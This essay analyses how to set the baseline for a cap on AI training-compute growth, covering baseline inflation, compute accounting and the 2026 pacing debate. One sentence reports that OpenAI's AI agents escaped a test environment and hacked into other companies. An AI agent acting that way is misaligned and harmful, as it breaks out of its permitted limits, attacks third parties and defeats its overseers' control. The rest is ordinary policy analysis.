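# Setting the baseline for a cap on AI compute growth: each developer's own record or an industry-wide standard

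## What a compute growth cap is and why its starting figure matters

A compute growth cap is a rule that limits how fast the computation used for the most advanced AI systems may rise from year to year. ("Compute" is the field's shorthand for computation and for the chips that perform it.) Unlike a ban or a fixed ceiling, it lets developers keep building larger systems, but limits how much larger each year's may be than the last. The rule must specify both a growth rate and a baseline, which is the figure that growth starts from. The growth rate tends to get the attention, but the baseline matters at least as much because it determines what each developer may train.

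### Training compute and the frontier

A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them through repeated arithmetic on text and other data. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a training run's size is its total FLOP. A common rough estimate for language models is six FLOP per parameter in use for each token of training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model that uses a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

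That is within range of the largest runs. In mid-2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 145 days for a run of that size.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given moment and, loosely, the few companies that build them. In a compute rule, it usually means the largest training run so far. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months. Across AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

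Whether this pace can last is less clear. Developers have scaled up by running more chips side by side, buying better chips and training for longer, but training time may be close to its limit. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, which accounts for roughly a third of the scaling since 2018. Training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 on current trends. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter also rises only about 2.5 times a year, half the rate of the largest runs, and the runs can't outgrow the chip supply forever. Epoch AI still expects the broad trends to continue through 2030. But growth may slow even without a cap, which matters to a drafter who sets a limit by comparison with "the trend".

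Regulators are drawn to compute mostly because they can count it. Ideas and data are easy to copy, and it is hard to agree on how much a company's methods improved last year. A very large training run needs huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which take about two years to build at the gigawatt scale, and the developer knows roughly how big the run will be before it starts. Models trained with more compute have also quite consistently performed better. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) gives much the same explanation for why limits on compute and other inputs are currently popular, saying they are "easy to measure and easy to agree to".

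Leicht also thinks such limits look fairly easy to game. A more basic objection is that a developer that learns to get twice as much out of every FLOP has, in effect, doubled its compute without using any more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who says that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from efficiency gains and not from more compute. So a growth cap slows one input, and how much it slows AI depends on how far the other inputs can make up the difference, which is an open empirical question.

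### The rule and the four ways to set its baseline

In its simplest form the rule is one line of arithmetic:

permitted compute = baseline × (1 + growth rate)

If the regulator keeps the rule for several years and lets the permitted figure grow from the original baseline, the growth compounds. With a limit of 50% a year, permitted compute is 1.5 times the baseline after one year, 2.25 times after two and about 3.4 times after three. This would slow growth severely. A tenfold increase in the largest run takes about 17 months at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, but would take between five and six years at 50%.

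The formula doesn't say whose past, if anyone's, the baseline should come from. There are four main answers.

- With an own-run baseline, each developer starts from its own largest past training run.
- With a shared-frontier baseline, all developers start from one figure, which the regulator takes from the largest run by anyone or from a schedule fixed in advance.
- With benchmark allocation, each developer gets permission according to an industry standard, so much compute per unit of output, whatever it used in the past.
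- With an auction, the regulator fixes a total for the whole industry and developers bid for shares of it.

Some of the terms come from emissions trading, where governments have had to make the same choice for power stations and steelworks. An allowance is permission to produce a stated amount of emissions, or in this case to use a stated amount of compute, in a stated period. Grandfathering means giving away free allowances in proportion to past use, and an own-run baseline is similar. If allowances are auctioned, the growth formula applies only to the industry's total, and bidding determines each developer's share instead of a baseline.

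### Five invented developers

In a made-up example, developers A, B, C and D have largest training runs of 100, 60, 30 and 10 arbitrary units of compute. Developer E is a new entrant with no qualifying run. The growth limit is 50% a year. The table gives the largest run each developer may carry out in the first year under two of the four baselines.

| Developer | Largest run so far | Permitted run, own-run baseline | Permitted run, shared-frontier baseline |
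|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| C | 30 | 45 | 150 |
| D | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 150 |

Developer A gets the same cap under either baseline. For everyone else, the baseline matters far more than the growth rate. To give D the 150 units in the right-hand column under an own-run baseline, the regulator would have to raise D's growth limit from 50% to 1,400%. No growth rate would help E, whose own-run baseline is zero.

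The shared column permits D to jump from 10 units to 150, though D may have neither the money nor the chips to do so. Both columns hold the largest run in the industry to 150, but the own-run column keeps the number of developers at the frontier at one, while the shared column lets up to five reach it. Someone who worries mainly about the power of the most powerful system might be indifferent between the two. Someone who worries about how many companies can build such a system would prefer the own-run column, and a competition authority would probably prefer the shared one.

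The choice creates two problems. The first is baseline inflation, which means raising one's measured use, before or during a scheme, to obtain a larger allowance later. Suppose D hears that an own-run baseline is coming and carries out a 20-unit run before the cut-off date, when it would otherwise have stayed at 10. Its permitted run becomes 30 instead of 15 in the first year, and 67.5 instead of about 34 in the third. D pays for the extra ten units once, but its allowance is larger every year, by a growing amount. D can do this without lying, because the run can be real, and even useful, and still be larger than D would have chosen without the rule. D could also get the larger allowance by misreporting its use, which would cost less than carrying out the run.

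The second problem is entrenchment, a rule's tendency to preserve the lead of firms that were ahead when it began. Under the own-run baseline, A starts with ten times D's compute and keeps that ratio for as long as both grow at the limit, while the gap between them widens from 90 units to 135 in the first year. The cap makes it illegal for D to try to close that gap by raising money and buying chips, the most reliable way to catch up that anyone has found so far. D could still catch up in products by using its compute better.

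### From a sentence in 2023 to the pacing debate of 2026

OpenAI, a company that a compute growth cap would bind, was an early supporter of the idea. In February 2023, it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out its approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. One sentence suggested that the leading developers might at some point need an agreement to "limit the rate of growth of compute" behind new models, but OpenAI named no rate and no starting figure. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* floated a similar agreement, backed by a new organisation, to limit the growth of frontier AI capability, rather than compute, to "a certain rate per year". The difference matters because a developer can calculate the FLOP of a run in advance, while a model's capability becomes clear only from tests, and people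 disagree about which tests to use.

Such proposals became mainstream within the industry only in the summer of 2026. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, traced the change to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades, and in June the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The Pacing the Frontier letter, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, followed within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

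In a passage that Reece (2026) quoted on 28 July, the signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They made a modest request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, for the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require. They did not yet specify how much to slow AI development or from what starting speed.

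In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The second step includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but Amodei's summary of it doesn't specify a unit for measuring them. Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf was criticising self-regulation in general, but the objection is stronger for a growth cap, because if the baseline were each developer's own training runs, the leading company would be using the law to preserve its lead.

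Amodei has instead proposed a waiting period, set in days, and thresholds, set by capability, neither of which needs a compute baseline. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered "an early outline" of legislation built on five principles. Three concern risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A developer with a significantly more capable new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later ones. The fifth is pacing itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's preferred method of blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds when safety and security haven't kept up.

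*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, meanwhile, will try a 14-day waiting period and has delayed the pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland, who works on forecasting at the AI Futures Project and would prefer caps on research compute, used the group's model to estimate that the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is probably a little low. If it is roughly right, a cap on only the largest training run would leave a good deal of progress unaffected.

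The AI Futures Project's proposals restrict compute directly, but as a share of what each company has. Under the August version, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) models a 15% cap on the share that goes to improving capabilities. A share needs no historical baseline, because the permitted amount depends on the chips a company has now. It also doesn't cap growth, since a company that doubles its chips doubles its permitted research. According to the August proposal, compute-based slowdowns "would apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government couldn't use them to punish a company it dislikes. That is a fair claim for a uniform percentage, but not for a growth cap with an own-run baseline, where the same 50% means 150 units for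 A and 15 for D.

Limits could also be based on a measure other than compute. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. He proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on this loss, and promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the exchange, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Loss does reflect efficiency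 gains in pretraining, which a count of FLOP does not.

Leicht's essay of 18 November distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates require developers to meet a safety standard before they go further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would need all three in sequence. On this scheme, Pachocki's common limits are safety gates and OpenAI's idea of May 2023 is a speed limit. A compute growth cap is an input limit, although its yearly rate makes it look like a speed limit. As with other input limits, the regulator can check compliance but can't be sure how compliance will affect the speed of progress.

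None of these documents appears to specify a baseline for compute growth, and no country appears to have a compute growth cap in force as of early December 2026. Leicht complains that nobody knows how pacing would work in practice, and that policymakers in a hurry will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one. For a growth cap written in a hurry, the most readily available figures would be the developers' own records of their past runs. Developers have read the same essays, and any developer that expects its record to become its baseline already has a reason to make its next run a large one, well before any bill is published.

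## Deciding what compute to count and who counts as one developer

A developer's record can yield different baselines, so before a regulator can use it, the rule has to specify which compute counts, in what unit, and which companies' compute to count together. In an example below, these choices change one developer's baseline by more than two years of permitted growth would.

### The largest run, a year's research or a share

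So far the examples have used the largest single training run. A run of that size occupies a big cluster for months, so it is hard to hide or pass off as something else. The rule could instead cover all the compute a developer uses for research and development (R&D) in a year, which adds experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Or it could cover only the share of a developer's compute that goes to improving capabilities, as Larsen and Dean propose.

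How much this choice matters depends on the share of R&D compute that the largest runs use. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), Felipe Calero estimates that final training runs, which produce the released models, use about 10% of R&D compute. If that holds for developer A, a final run of 100 units implies 1,000 units of yearly R&D. A 50% growth cap on single runs would limit each of A's runs to 150 units next year but let A double the other 900 units of R&D. If the 50% cap applied only to yearly R&D, A could put nearly all of its 1,500 permitted units into one run. Calero therefore recommends a hard cap on R&D compute and a progressive tax just below it, with a cap on individual runs as a backstop.

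The 10% figure is fairly shaky. It rests on one company in one year, OpenAI in 2024, plus some evidence from smaller Chinese companies, as Calero admits in a footnote. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors that September, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to get a total of $5 billion, and estimated that about $500 million of that went on final runs. The largest of these, for GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost of the run anywhere from about $130 million to almost $1.2 billion.

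Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If final runs got twice as much computation per dollar as the rest of R&D, 10% of the spending would be about 18% of the FLOP. More recently, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, with less than a third estimated to serve customers, but this doesn't show how much went to final runs. The claim that final runs take a minority of R&D compute is therefore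 reasonably well supported, but for most companies the figure of a tenth is a guess.

Even if the figure is only roughly right, it weakens the case for a cap on single runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying training runs while research continues builds up a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used at full scale. Progress could then come in a burst once larger runs are legal, and in the meantime other countries could steal the methods. Calero notes, however, that some methods show their benefits only at scale. Training models to reason would not have worked on a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, however many experiments researchers had run. A cap on single runs may therefore slow research somewhat, though nobody seems to know by how much.

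A baseline based on a developer's own run is also much easier to inflate than one based on its yearly R&D compute. If D's 10-unit run is a tenth of its yearly R&D compute, D can double its own-run baseline by moving 10 units from experiments into its next run, without buying any chips. To double the R&D baseline, D would need another 100 units of compute.

A cap that counts all R&D compute is hard to enforce because that compute is spread across many small jobs. Calero suggests a rough check: subtract the compute used to serve customers from the company's total. But a company could label research as serving customers, which is harder to do with a very large training run.

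### Accounting choices that move the baseline

The most useful starting point is *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025), which sets out seven principles. Under these principles, developers should count everything they spend on a project, except open resources they got free from others and work that only reduces risks to society. They may use reasonable estimates, but must file itemised reports that an auditor can check. Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the standards regularly.

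Casper and colleagues had thresholds in mind, such as a law that applies to any model above 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer always wants a low count under a threshold, but under a growth cap with a historical baseline it wants a high count in the baseline period and a low one afterwards, so a loose definition can help it in both periods.

Suppose B's 60-unit run consists of 40 units of pretraining and 20 of reinforcement learning. B also used 12 units on a failed attempt, 9 on generating training data and 15 on a "teacher" model, whose outputs it used to train the final model (a technique called distillation).

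| What the rule counts | B's baseline | Permitted after one year at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 40 | 60 |
| The whole final run | 60 | 90 |
| The final run, failed attempt, generated data and teacher | 96 | 144 |

Any row could be defensible if the regulator uses the same one every year. But if it sets the baseline using the bottom row and checks compliance using the top one, B could use 144 units for pretraining alone, 3.6 times what it used before, and still comply with a 50% cap.

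Leaving out reinforcement learning would once have made little difference, because pretraining was 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. Developers now put significant compute into later training, distillation and synthetic data (training data that a model generates). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends excluding discarded branches of development. Casper and colleagues object that developers could then omit substantial parts of their work, and Calero would count failed runs too. But if failed runs count towards a baseline, a developer could raise its own by starting a huge run before the cut-off date, without caring much whether it succeeds.

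Distillation can make a model look very cheap. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure excluded the cost of the stronger model that served as V3's teacher. Synthetic data creates a similar problem, because generating it takes a lot of compute but little money. A developer that generated its data in the baseline year could free up compute for training by later buying data from human writers, which takes money but no compute. This is one reason to track cost as well as compute.

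The exemption for open resources needs a limit too. Otherwise, a developer could release a half-finished model to the public, resume training it, and count only the remaining work. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began.

A cap also needs a unit of compute. Calero prefers FLOP, arguing that it is harder to game than spending or chip-hours. Larsen and Dean would have companies log chip-hours and convert them into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. A chip-hour of reinforcement learning usually contains less arithmetic than one of pretraining, so a company that does a lot of reinforcement learning looks larger in chip-hours than in FLOP. Converting chip-hours into FLOP can also introduce errors. Denain and Wu rate Nvidia's H800 chip at a peak of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit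 numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A regulator that used the wrong rating would be off by about half, as much as the sample industry grows in a year.

Even the date of a training run is open to argument. Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 run probably lasted from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released the model in February 2025. If the baseline year is 2024, the run counts under a rule based on when training ended, but not under one based on the release date. The regulator also can't simply use each developer's newest flagship, because Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

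Regularly updating the standards for counting compute makes sense for a threshold but is awkward for a growth cap. Whenever the standards change what counts, this year's figure can't be compared with the baseline until the regulator recalculates the baseline too. The regulator can only do that if developers have kept itemised records and not just a total.

### Which work improves capabilities

A cap on R&D or on a share of compute must also distinguish work that makes AI more capable from other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition with three properties: restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress, the restriction should still work if companies reframe their work to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Classifying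 everything an AI company does as capabilities work would satisfy all three. They still prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use compute for safety research and for serving outside customers, whose access spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

They accept that the line will be fuzzy and would rather over-count than under-count. They treat uses that need little compute as negligible, and exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, though they would drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to judge. Larsen and Dean likewise count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify in its report any claim that an activity reduces risk without improving capabilities.

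Over-counting is a sensible bias for a cap on the current share, but it is less safe for a historical baseline. If the regulator counts 20 units of harmless product work as capabilities R&D in the baseline year, the developer can later drop that work and put the 20 units into real capabilities research, in addition to any growth the cap allows.

### Affiliates and splitting

A cap on each company needs a rule for what counts as one company. Calero warns that company-level caps encourage developers to split into several entities, and that a regulator would have to prevent this or count related entities together. With a shared baseline for yearly R&D, developer A would double its allowance by becoming two companies. Splitting achieves little under an own-run baseline unless the rule is generous to new entrants, because a new affiliate starts from zero. Affiliates could also get around a cap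 on single runs if one trained a model up to the limit and handed it to another for further training.

Casper and colleagues define a single developer so that it can include several legal entities in formal partnership. If partners split a project, their compute would still be counted together. But this definition depends on a formal agreement, and affiliates under one owner may not need one to work together.

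A drafter would therefore probably want an ownership test too. The simplest treats companies as one developer if the same owner holds more than half of the votes in each, directly or through other companies. This test is easy to apply, but an owner can easily stay just below the threshold. A lower threshold, such as a quarter, catches more arrangements but also more ordinary investments. Google has invested in Anthropic, its competitor, and a low enough threshold would merge the two. A control test avoids this because it depends on who can appoint the board or direct the use of the chips, but it leads to more disputes. The tests work best if companies count as one developer when they meet any of them.

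The regulator also has to decide what happens to baselines when developers merge or split. If A bought C, the merged developer's largest run would still be 100 units, but its yearly R&D figure would be the sum of the two. If A split in two, the regulator would have to divide A's old baseline between the parts or let each part keep all of it.

Calero proposes counting compute that a company controls, including what it buys from others, if the results benefit its R&D. This is a better rule than assigning compute to whoever owns the chips. OpenAI owned hardly any of the compute it used in 2024, and SpaceX now rents out data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

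### Verified compute allocation disclosures

All of these rules need records that someone outside the company can check. The most detailed proposal is for verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular, third-party-audited reports on how a company uses its compute. Larsen and Dean describe four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also records the code and datasets, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it records whether the results feed back into training.
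2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, with AI classifiers and human reviewers. It also estimates idle compute, such as spare machines and racks not yet in use.
3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, together with its methods, conversion ratios, unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to their compute.
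4. The auditor verifies the report.

In Larsen and Dean's made-up example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities R&D and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers in ways that feed back into training, 4% runs safeguards against misuse, 4% goes to other R&D and 7% is idle. They would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

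Lifland explains that an auditor has to check that the compute it can see goes where the company says, and make sure it isn't missing any. The second task is probably harder when a company can rent chips from someone else. Larsen and Dean think the basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

The published percentages aren't enough for a growth cap. A and D could report the same split while A uses ten times as much compute, so the regulator would need the amounts in the underlying logs. It would also need them for the baseline period, and no company can go back and log last year's jobs properly. The drafter can use an earlier year with poor records or wait for a year with verified records, but then every developer will know in advance which year will count.

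### Better methods that need little compute

Even perfect records of compute would miss much of the progress, because some advances take very little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of FLOP. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, less than a ten-millionth of the compute for Grok 4.

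Barnett then found that about half of the improvements would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100 chips. Any growth cap now under discussion would be far looser than either limit. But among improvements that needed more than negligible compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

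The study probably understates how much compute research takes, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the large tests that show whether an idea still works at scale. It also covers only pretraining and only open models. And it counts improvements without weighting them by how much each one helped, so half of the improvements may account for more or less than half of the progress. On the other hand, researchers short of compute would learn to use less of it. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the development of better methods dramatically. Calero's claim that an R&D cap is the closest thing to a speed brake could still be right, but judging by Barnett's numbers, the brake would probably be weak unless the cap is very tight.

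Barnett also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. If a growth cap left that rate unchanged, a 50% increase in compute over a year would be equivalent to a 4.5-fold increase with no improvement in methods. A fivefold increase in compute would be equivalent to a 15-fold one. A tenfold gain would therefore take about 18 months at the slower rate, instead of 10. A regulator could try to measure capability directly, but only once a model exists. In August, AI Futures Project suggested using a combined index of test results, with some tests kept private to make the index harder to game.

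## Caps on growth from each developer's own largest run

Once a regulator has decided what to count, each developer's own largest training run is the easiest baseline to find, because the regulator needs only that developer's records and doesn't have to compare companies that build different things. Whoever drafts the rule still has to choose whether the baseline stays fixed at a past date or moves with each new run.

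### A fixed baseline and an updating one

With a fixed baseline, the regulator takes the largest run the developer finished before a cut-off date and lets the allowance grow from there. If g is the growth limit and t is the number of years since the rule began,

permitted compute = baseline × (1 + g)ᵗ

At 50%, this gives the sample industry the familiar 150, 90, 45, 15 and 0 units after one year.

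With an updating baseline, the regulator starts again each year from what the developer actually did:

permitted compute next year = largest run this year × (1 + g)

The two rules set different limits only when a developer trains less than it is allowed to. The updating version also has to limit growth per year rather than per run, because a developer allowed to make each run 50% larger than the last could do three runs in a year and end with one 3.4 times as large as the run it started from.

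A limit of about 50% a year is close to one of the earliest proposals. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 58%, until 2050.

### What an inflated baseline is worth

Suppose a developer makes its last run before the cut-off larger than it otherwise would have, by a fraction x. Every later allowance is then 1 + x times what it would have been. The developer could also have reached an allowance of that size by waiting, and the wait h satisfies

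(1 + g)ʰ = 1 + x, so h = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g)

A developer that inflates its baseline by x therefore gains a head start of h years. With x at 40% and g at 50%, h is 0.336 / 0.405 = 0.83 years, or about ten months. The developer gets each allowance that much earlier for as long as the rule lasts.

The table gives the head start in months for other values.

| Growth limit | Baseline 10% larger | Baseline 40% larger | Baseline 100% larger |
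|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 6 | 22 | 46 |
| 50% a year | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 100% a year | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The stricter the cap, the more a developer gains by inflating its baseline. A government worried enough to choose a 20% cap therefore also gives developers the strongest reason to inflate their baselines.

Before the cap, a developer growing at the industry's recent pace of about fivefold a year adds 40% in about two and a half months. So each month of ordinary growth before the cut-off equals roughly four months of permitted growth after it. A developer could add 40% by extending a 100-day run to 140 days on the same chips. Frontier runs have been lengthening by about that much every year, so a regulator would struggle to tell such an extension from normal practice.

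The AI Futures Project thinks the US leads China by four to eight months in raw capabilities. That lead is measured at today's speed, so it can't be compared with the ten months. At today's speed, the extra 40% amounts to two and a half months, which is still a substantial part of the lead.

### When the extra run pays for itself

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as in 2023. If A's planned run would cost $500 million, and cost rises in proportion to compute, making it 40% larger would cost another $200 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $200 million every day and a half.

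If C is the cost of the planned run and v is what a one-year head start is worth to the developer, inflation pays when

v × ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + g) > x × C

For A, the head start has to be worth more than about $240 million a year, or $20 million a month, and it may well be worth much more. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted in Willison (2026), writes that developers recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A ten-month head start over a rival is longer than that period.

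Ball's point also shows that the main drawback of inflating a run is probably the delay, not the bill for chips. If A gets its larger run by training for 40 days longer, it releases the model 40 days later. A can avoid the delay by moving chips from experiments to the run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that developers could keep scaling training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if their total compute grows more slowly. If final runs take about a tenth of R&D compute, a 40% larger run needs only another 4% of the year's R&D compute.

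Inflating a run slightly wastes little money. A developer normally stops enlarging a run when more compute would no longer be worth its price, so just above that size, the improvement in the model is still worth almost as much as the extra compute costs. The waste becomes serious only for large increases, while the head start grows more and more slowly as x increases.

A developer gains nothing by inflating its baseline if it lacks the money or chips to reach the cap anyway. It also has to discount any gain by the chance that the rule is never adopted. If A thinks there is a one in four chance of a cap with an own-run baseline, the head start has to be worth $80 million a month, instead of $20 million, to justify inflating the baseline.

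If A, B, C and D all inflate their baselines by 40%, none of them gains on the others, and the main effect is to put the whole industry ten months further along the permitted path. But a developer that held back alone would fall ten months behind its rivals. D may be the most tempted to inflate, because it gets the same head start as A for a tenth of the cost and the cut-off date is its last chance to catch up.

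### The penalty for training less

An updating baseline creates a different problem, because a developer that trains below its limit in one year gets a lower limit in later years. Suppose B may train 90 units in the first year but uses only 72, perhaps because money is short or because it wants to finish safety tests first. Its limit in the second year is 108 units, compared with 135 under a fixed baseline. If B then trains at the limit, it gets 162 units in the third year instead of 202.5. B used 80% of its first-year allowance, so by the earlier formula, one year below its limit has permanently put it ln(1 / 0.8) / ln(1.5) = 0.55 years behind.

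B can avoid this by adding 18 units of training that it doesn't need, so a rule meant to slow the use of compute would give B a reason to use more.

When a regulator sets next year's target from this year's performance, firms adjust this year's performance to get an easier target. Economists call this general problem the ratchet effect. The National Academies' 2002 review of American fuel-economy rules, *Potential Modifications of and Alternatives to CAFE*, warned that carmakers would avoid exceeding their standards for fear that improvements would lead to tighter ones. Instead of holding back good performance as a carmaker does, an AI developer would add unnecessary compute to raise its next cap.

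The remedy is to credit permitted compute instead of actual compute. If the regulator calculates B's second-year allowance from the 90 units it was allowed in the first, B gets 135 units whatever it trained. This removes the penalty but also the updating, because multiplying each year's permitted figure by 1.5 reproduces the fixed-baseline formula. It also lets B save up unused growth. If B trains nothing larger than 60 units for two years, it may train a run of 202.5 units in the third, more than three times its previous largest.

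A compromise is to credit permitted compute but also forbid any run more than, say, 2.25 times the developer's largest so far, which is two years of growth. B's 72-unit year would not reduce its allowance of 135, because the limit would be 2.25 × 72, or 162. If B instead stayed at 60 units for two years, its next run could be no larger than 2.25 × 60, or 135.

A developer's own latest model is a safer reference point for triggering a test than for setting a limit. Under Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, as a member of its staff explained in a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company checked whether six months had passed since its last comprehensive assessment, or whether effective compute (which adjusts for better methods) had grown more than fourfold since then. A larger run brought the next assessment closer and did not give the company permission for more growth,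 so the company had nothing to gain from inflating it. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the new one.

### How far behind the followers stay

If all developers train at the limit, the ratios between them stay fixed while the rule lasts, but A's lead over D grows from 90 units to about 304 after three years. The rule also changes how long a developer takes to reach A's starting level, which may be the more useful way to see the effect.

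| Developer | Permitted after one year | Permitted after three years | Time to reach A's first 100 units at fivefold growth | The same at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 337.5 | – | – |
| B | 90 | 202.5 | 4 months | 15 months |
| C | 45 | 101.25 | 9 months | 3 years |
| D | 15 | 33.75 | 17 months | 5 years and 8 months |
| E | 0 | 0 | – | Never |

Without a cap, D is 17 months behind A, or about one generation of models. The cap alone widens that gap to almost six years.

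This somewhat overstates the lag in what the models can do. If methods keep improving at the rate that Barnett cites, D could match A's starting capability in about 18 months even under the cap. That assumes better methods reach D as quickly as they reach A, which is doubtful when the leading companies keep theirs secret. A's models would also have improved by then. The fixed ratio of ten to one matters more than whether the absolute gap is 90 units or has widened to 300, because performance tends to improve with each multiplication of compute.

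### The Bryan bill

The US Senate once came close to passing a rule of this kind for cars. Since the 1970s, US law had required every carmaker to meet the same average fuel economy, which was 27.5 miles per gallon by 1990. Makers of small cars met it easily, but makers of large ones struggled. In June 1989, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada introduced a bill that would instead have required each carmaker to improve on its own past average by the same percentage (U.S. Congress, *Motor Vehicle Fuel Efficiency Act of 1990*, 1990).

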